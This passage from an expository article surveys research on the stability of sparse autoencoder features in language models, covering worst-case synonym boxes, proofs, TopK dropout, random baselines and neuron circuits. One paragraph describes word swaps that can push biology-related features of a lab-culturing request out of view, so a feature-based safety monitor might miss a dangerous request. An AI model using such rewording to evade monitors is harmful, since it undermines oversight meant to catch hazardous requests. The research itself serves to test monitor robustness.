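If 11 of the 20 features stay, the two sets contain 29 distinct features in total, and the index is 11/29, or 0.38. The table gives averages over all layers for the sparse autoencoders they tested. The last two columns come from boxes around larger rewrites.

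| Model | One synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

With one synonym, about 11 of the top 20 features survive in GPT-2, and 17 or 18 in Gemma 2 2B. These counts come from a search for the worst point in a box that contains the activations of both versions of a sentence, so they are not averages over real synonym swaps. If the two versions have activations (1.0, 0.5) and (1.4, 0.2), for example, the box also contains (1.4, 0.5), which may not correspond to any sentence. More features may therefore survive in real sentences than these counts suggest. The search could also have missed a worse point, in which case the true minimum for the box is lower.

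The same caution applies to Ladner and Althoff's main example, a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B had labels related to biology, such as mold growth. The researchers built a box from word swaps such as "someone" to "somebody" and found a point in it where all four dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on these labels might miss a dangerous request. However, the example shows only that such a point exists in the box, and writing "somebody" may not be enough to reach it.

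### Proving that features stay active

A search can show that the overlap falls to a certain level, but it can't rule out a further fall. For a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff used interval bounds to calculate the lowest and highest score each feature can have in the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest score. Suppose a feature's lowest score is 5. If only 12 others can reach 5, the feature can't fall below 13th place. If 40 others can, the method can't guarantee that the feature stays in the top 20, even though those 40 may never reach 5 together.

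Stable features would be worthless if they didn't reflect the model, since an autoencoder that always reported the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also proved limits on how far the rebuilt activations can be from the real ones anywhere in the box. They describe the possible activations with zonotopes, which are sets of the form

$$\{\,c + \beta_1g_1 + \dots + \beta_pg_p \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1\,\}$$

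where $c$ is the centre and each $g_i$ is a direction in which the values can vary. Unlike plain intervals, zonotopes keep track of values that vary together. Take the earlier example of a unit and its exact copy, where interval bounds could only place the difference between −0.6 and 0.6. A zonotope describes both outputs as $0.3 + 0.2\beta_1 - 0.1\beta_2$, so their difference is exactly 0. At a nonlinearity, the method uses a straight-line approximation and adds a range for the error, which keeps the proof valid but makes its limits looser.

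The proven limits on the error grew in GPT-2's later layers. The largest errors that an attack could find also grew, so loose proofs can't fully explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This reduced the proven limit on the error by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. Yet the proofs could guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features, a minimum overlap of less than 0.1. With only 14 active features on average, though, a list of 20 must often include inactive ones, and losing those would hardly affect an explanation.

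They think the remaining instability may come from the language model itself. Swapping in a single synonym changed the model's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, and if the model treats two versions of a sentence differently, its features should differ too. The classifiers in the 2025 study seem to be evidence against this, but they tested whether a broad property survived, which can happen even when the predicted next word changes. Measuring the overlap separately for the 79% of swaps that didn't change the prediction would help show how much of the instability comes from the autoencoder.

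### Why features drop out

Sets of features can also be unstable when nobody searches for a worst case. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that in real language models, adding an adjective to a noun (e.g. "yellow" to "shovel") switched off some features that had been active for the noun. If features simply added up, "yellow shovel" would keep the features for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Sufficiently wide autoencoders came close to this additive behavior on artificial data with known features.

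A feature that fires for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel" needs a narrower label than "shovel". Looking at the whole set of active features doesn't solve the problem. Bolik and colleagues found that these sets matched human categories no better than the model's raw activations. The sets were also nearly unrelated to people's judgements of how typical something is of its category, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

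Some features may disappear because of how an autoencoder limits the number of active ones. A common type, TopK, keeps only the $k$ features with the highest scores. Suppose the lowest-scoring feature it keeps has a score of 2.01 and the next feature has a score of 2.00. If the second score rises to 2.02, the first feature drops out, even though its own score stays the same.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect by paraphrasing texts for GPT-2. When they raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature (one active between 0.5% and 5% of the time) stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. The total number of features made little difference. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

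A higher $k$ made the rebuilt activations more accurate, so a common measure of an autoencoder's quality improved while its rare features became less reliable. Training features to keep their rank above their closest rivals raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.83 percentage points. Some of the losses may be correct, because a rare feature can represent a particular wording that the paraphrase removes.

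### Do the features belong to the network?

If an autoencoder's features belong to the network rather than to the autoencoder, training should find directions much better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by limiting what their autoencoders could learn. In one version, the decoder's directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction. Its labels scored 0.87 at predicting when features fired, compared with 0.90 for normal training. On a test of changing facts in the model's output, this version scored 0.73 and normal training scored 0.72.

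These results make high scores less convincing, but the restricted directions were not purely random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Freezing the directions completely reduced performance more. The share of the variation in the model's activations that the autoencoder could rebuild fell from 85% to 58% in one comparison, and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6.

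Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself.

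A stricter evaluation can distinguish trained features from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs that people had annotated with attributes such as belly pattern. For each attribute, they looked for up to three features whose combined firing matched it best. Combinations matched better than single features, so even in a sparse autoencoder a concept may not have a feature of its own.

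They then edited photographs to change one attribute, for example from a solid belly to a striped one. The features for the added attribute should switch on and those for the removed attribute should switch off:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the share of pairs in which the matched features switch on minus the share in which they switch off. If the features for "striped" switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, $\Delta_{\text{added}}$ is 0.35. If the features for "solid" switch on in 10% and off in 30%, $\Delta_{\text{removed}}$ is −0.20, and the total score is 0.55.

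Trained autoencoders scored clearly higher on this test than untrained ones, which scored close to zero. This is good evidence that training finds something related to human concepts, though an untrained autoencoder is a weaker baseline than the partly random ones Korznikov and colleagues used. Klotz and colleagues found that larger autoencoders could match the notes better while responding less reliably to the edits. Because the edits are visible, the test can't show whether a feature would ignore an invisible change.

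Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found in *From Activation to Intervention* that two features could have nearly the same top-scoring images and fire on nearly the same parts of them, even though one tracked whether a pattern was present and the other tracked how dense it was. They changed one feature at a time and rebuilt the image to see the effect. In one test with bird photographs, an AI model guessed which of two images activated a feature more. It was right 62.8% of the time with a written description, 66.3% with top-scoring images, and 68.2% when it also had the rebuilt ones. The rebuilt images helped in most settings, but not all.

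### The case for plain neurons

If sparse autoencoders have these problems, single neurons may be worth labeling after all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They kept the neurons that seemed to influence the answer most and set all the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. When they left the other neurons alone and replaced the activations of those 200, the model lost nearly all of that preference.

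Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits made of neurons with the same accuracy. Previous comparisons favoured the features partly because they measured a block's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. Measuring activations right after the nonlinearity made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, which fits the idea that the nonlinearity gives single neurons a special role. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so using them avoids the errors an autoencoder makes when it reconstructs a layer's activations.

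Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for this question and sorted 23 with especially meaningful labels into six groups. Changing the activations of five of these groups altered the model's top answer in ways that fitted the labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

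This is stronger evidence for single neurons than the 2023 tests on GPT-2 XL, in which no single neuron changed an answer in the predicted way. But Arora and colleagues, like Bau and colleagues with the ski resort, started from influential neurons rather than from labels, so the result doesn't show how reliable a typical label is. The neurons in a small circuit can also be polysemantic, and may have a different function in other tasks. The test questions are ordinary, so they don't test how the neurons behave under attack.

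### Whether a network thinks in features

Replacing neurons with features still assumes that a network computes with parts that people can name one by one. The most ambitious form of this idea, the strong feature hypothesis, holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on features, each with its own direction and a meaning people can understand. If so, a long enough list of labels would completely describe the network.

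There is good evidence that networks store some things as directions. The stronger claim, that they store everything this way, is much more doubtful. A program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, and a network might need something similar. That counter would have a clear function, but no label describing the input's content would fit it.

A longer list of features may not bring more understanding. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six features. A large autoencoder could learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". Each label might be accurate, but the list would not show how the network combines colour with shape.

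Long before sparse autoencoders, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something without storing it as an explicit statement. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of the way many of its parts work together, without any part that represents the rule for moving knights. Even a program with an explicit rule would need other parts to apply it. If those parts also needed explicit rules, the explanation would never end.

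A correct label can also leave out how the network computes the feature. A feature labelled "Arabic text" might depend on Arabic letters or on Arabic grammar, and either version would fire on an ordinary Arabic newspaper. Only the version that depends on letters would also fire on Persian, which uses nearly the same alphabet. To predict such misfires, researchers have to study the calculations that lead to the feature, whether the label belongs to a single neuron or to a direction.
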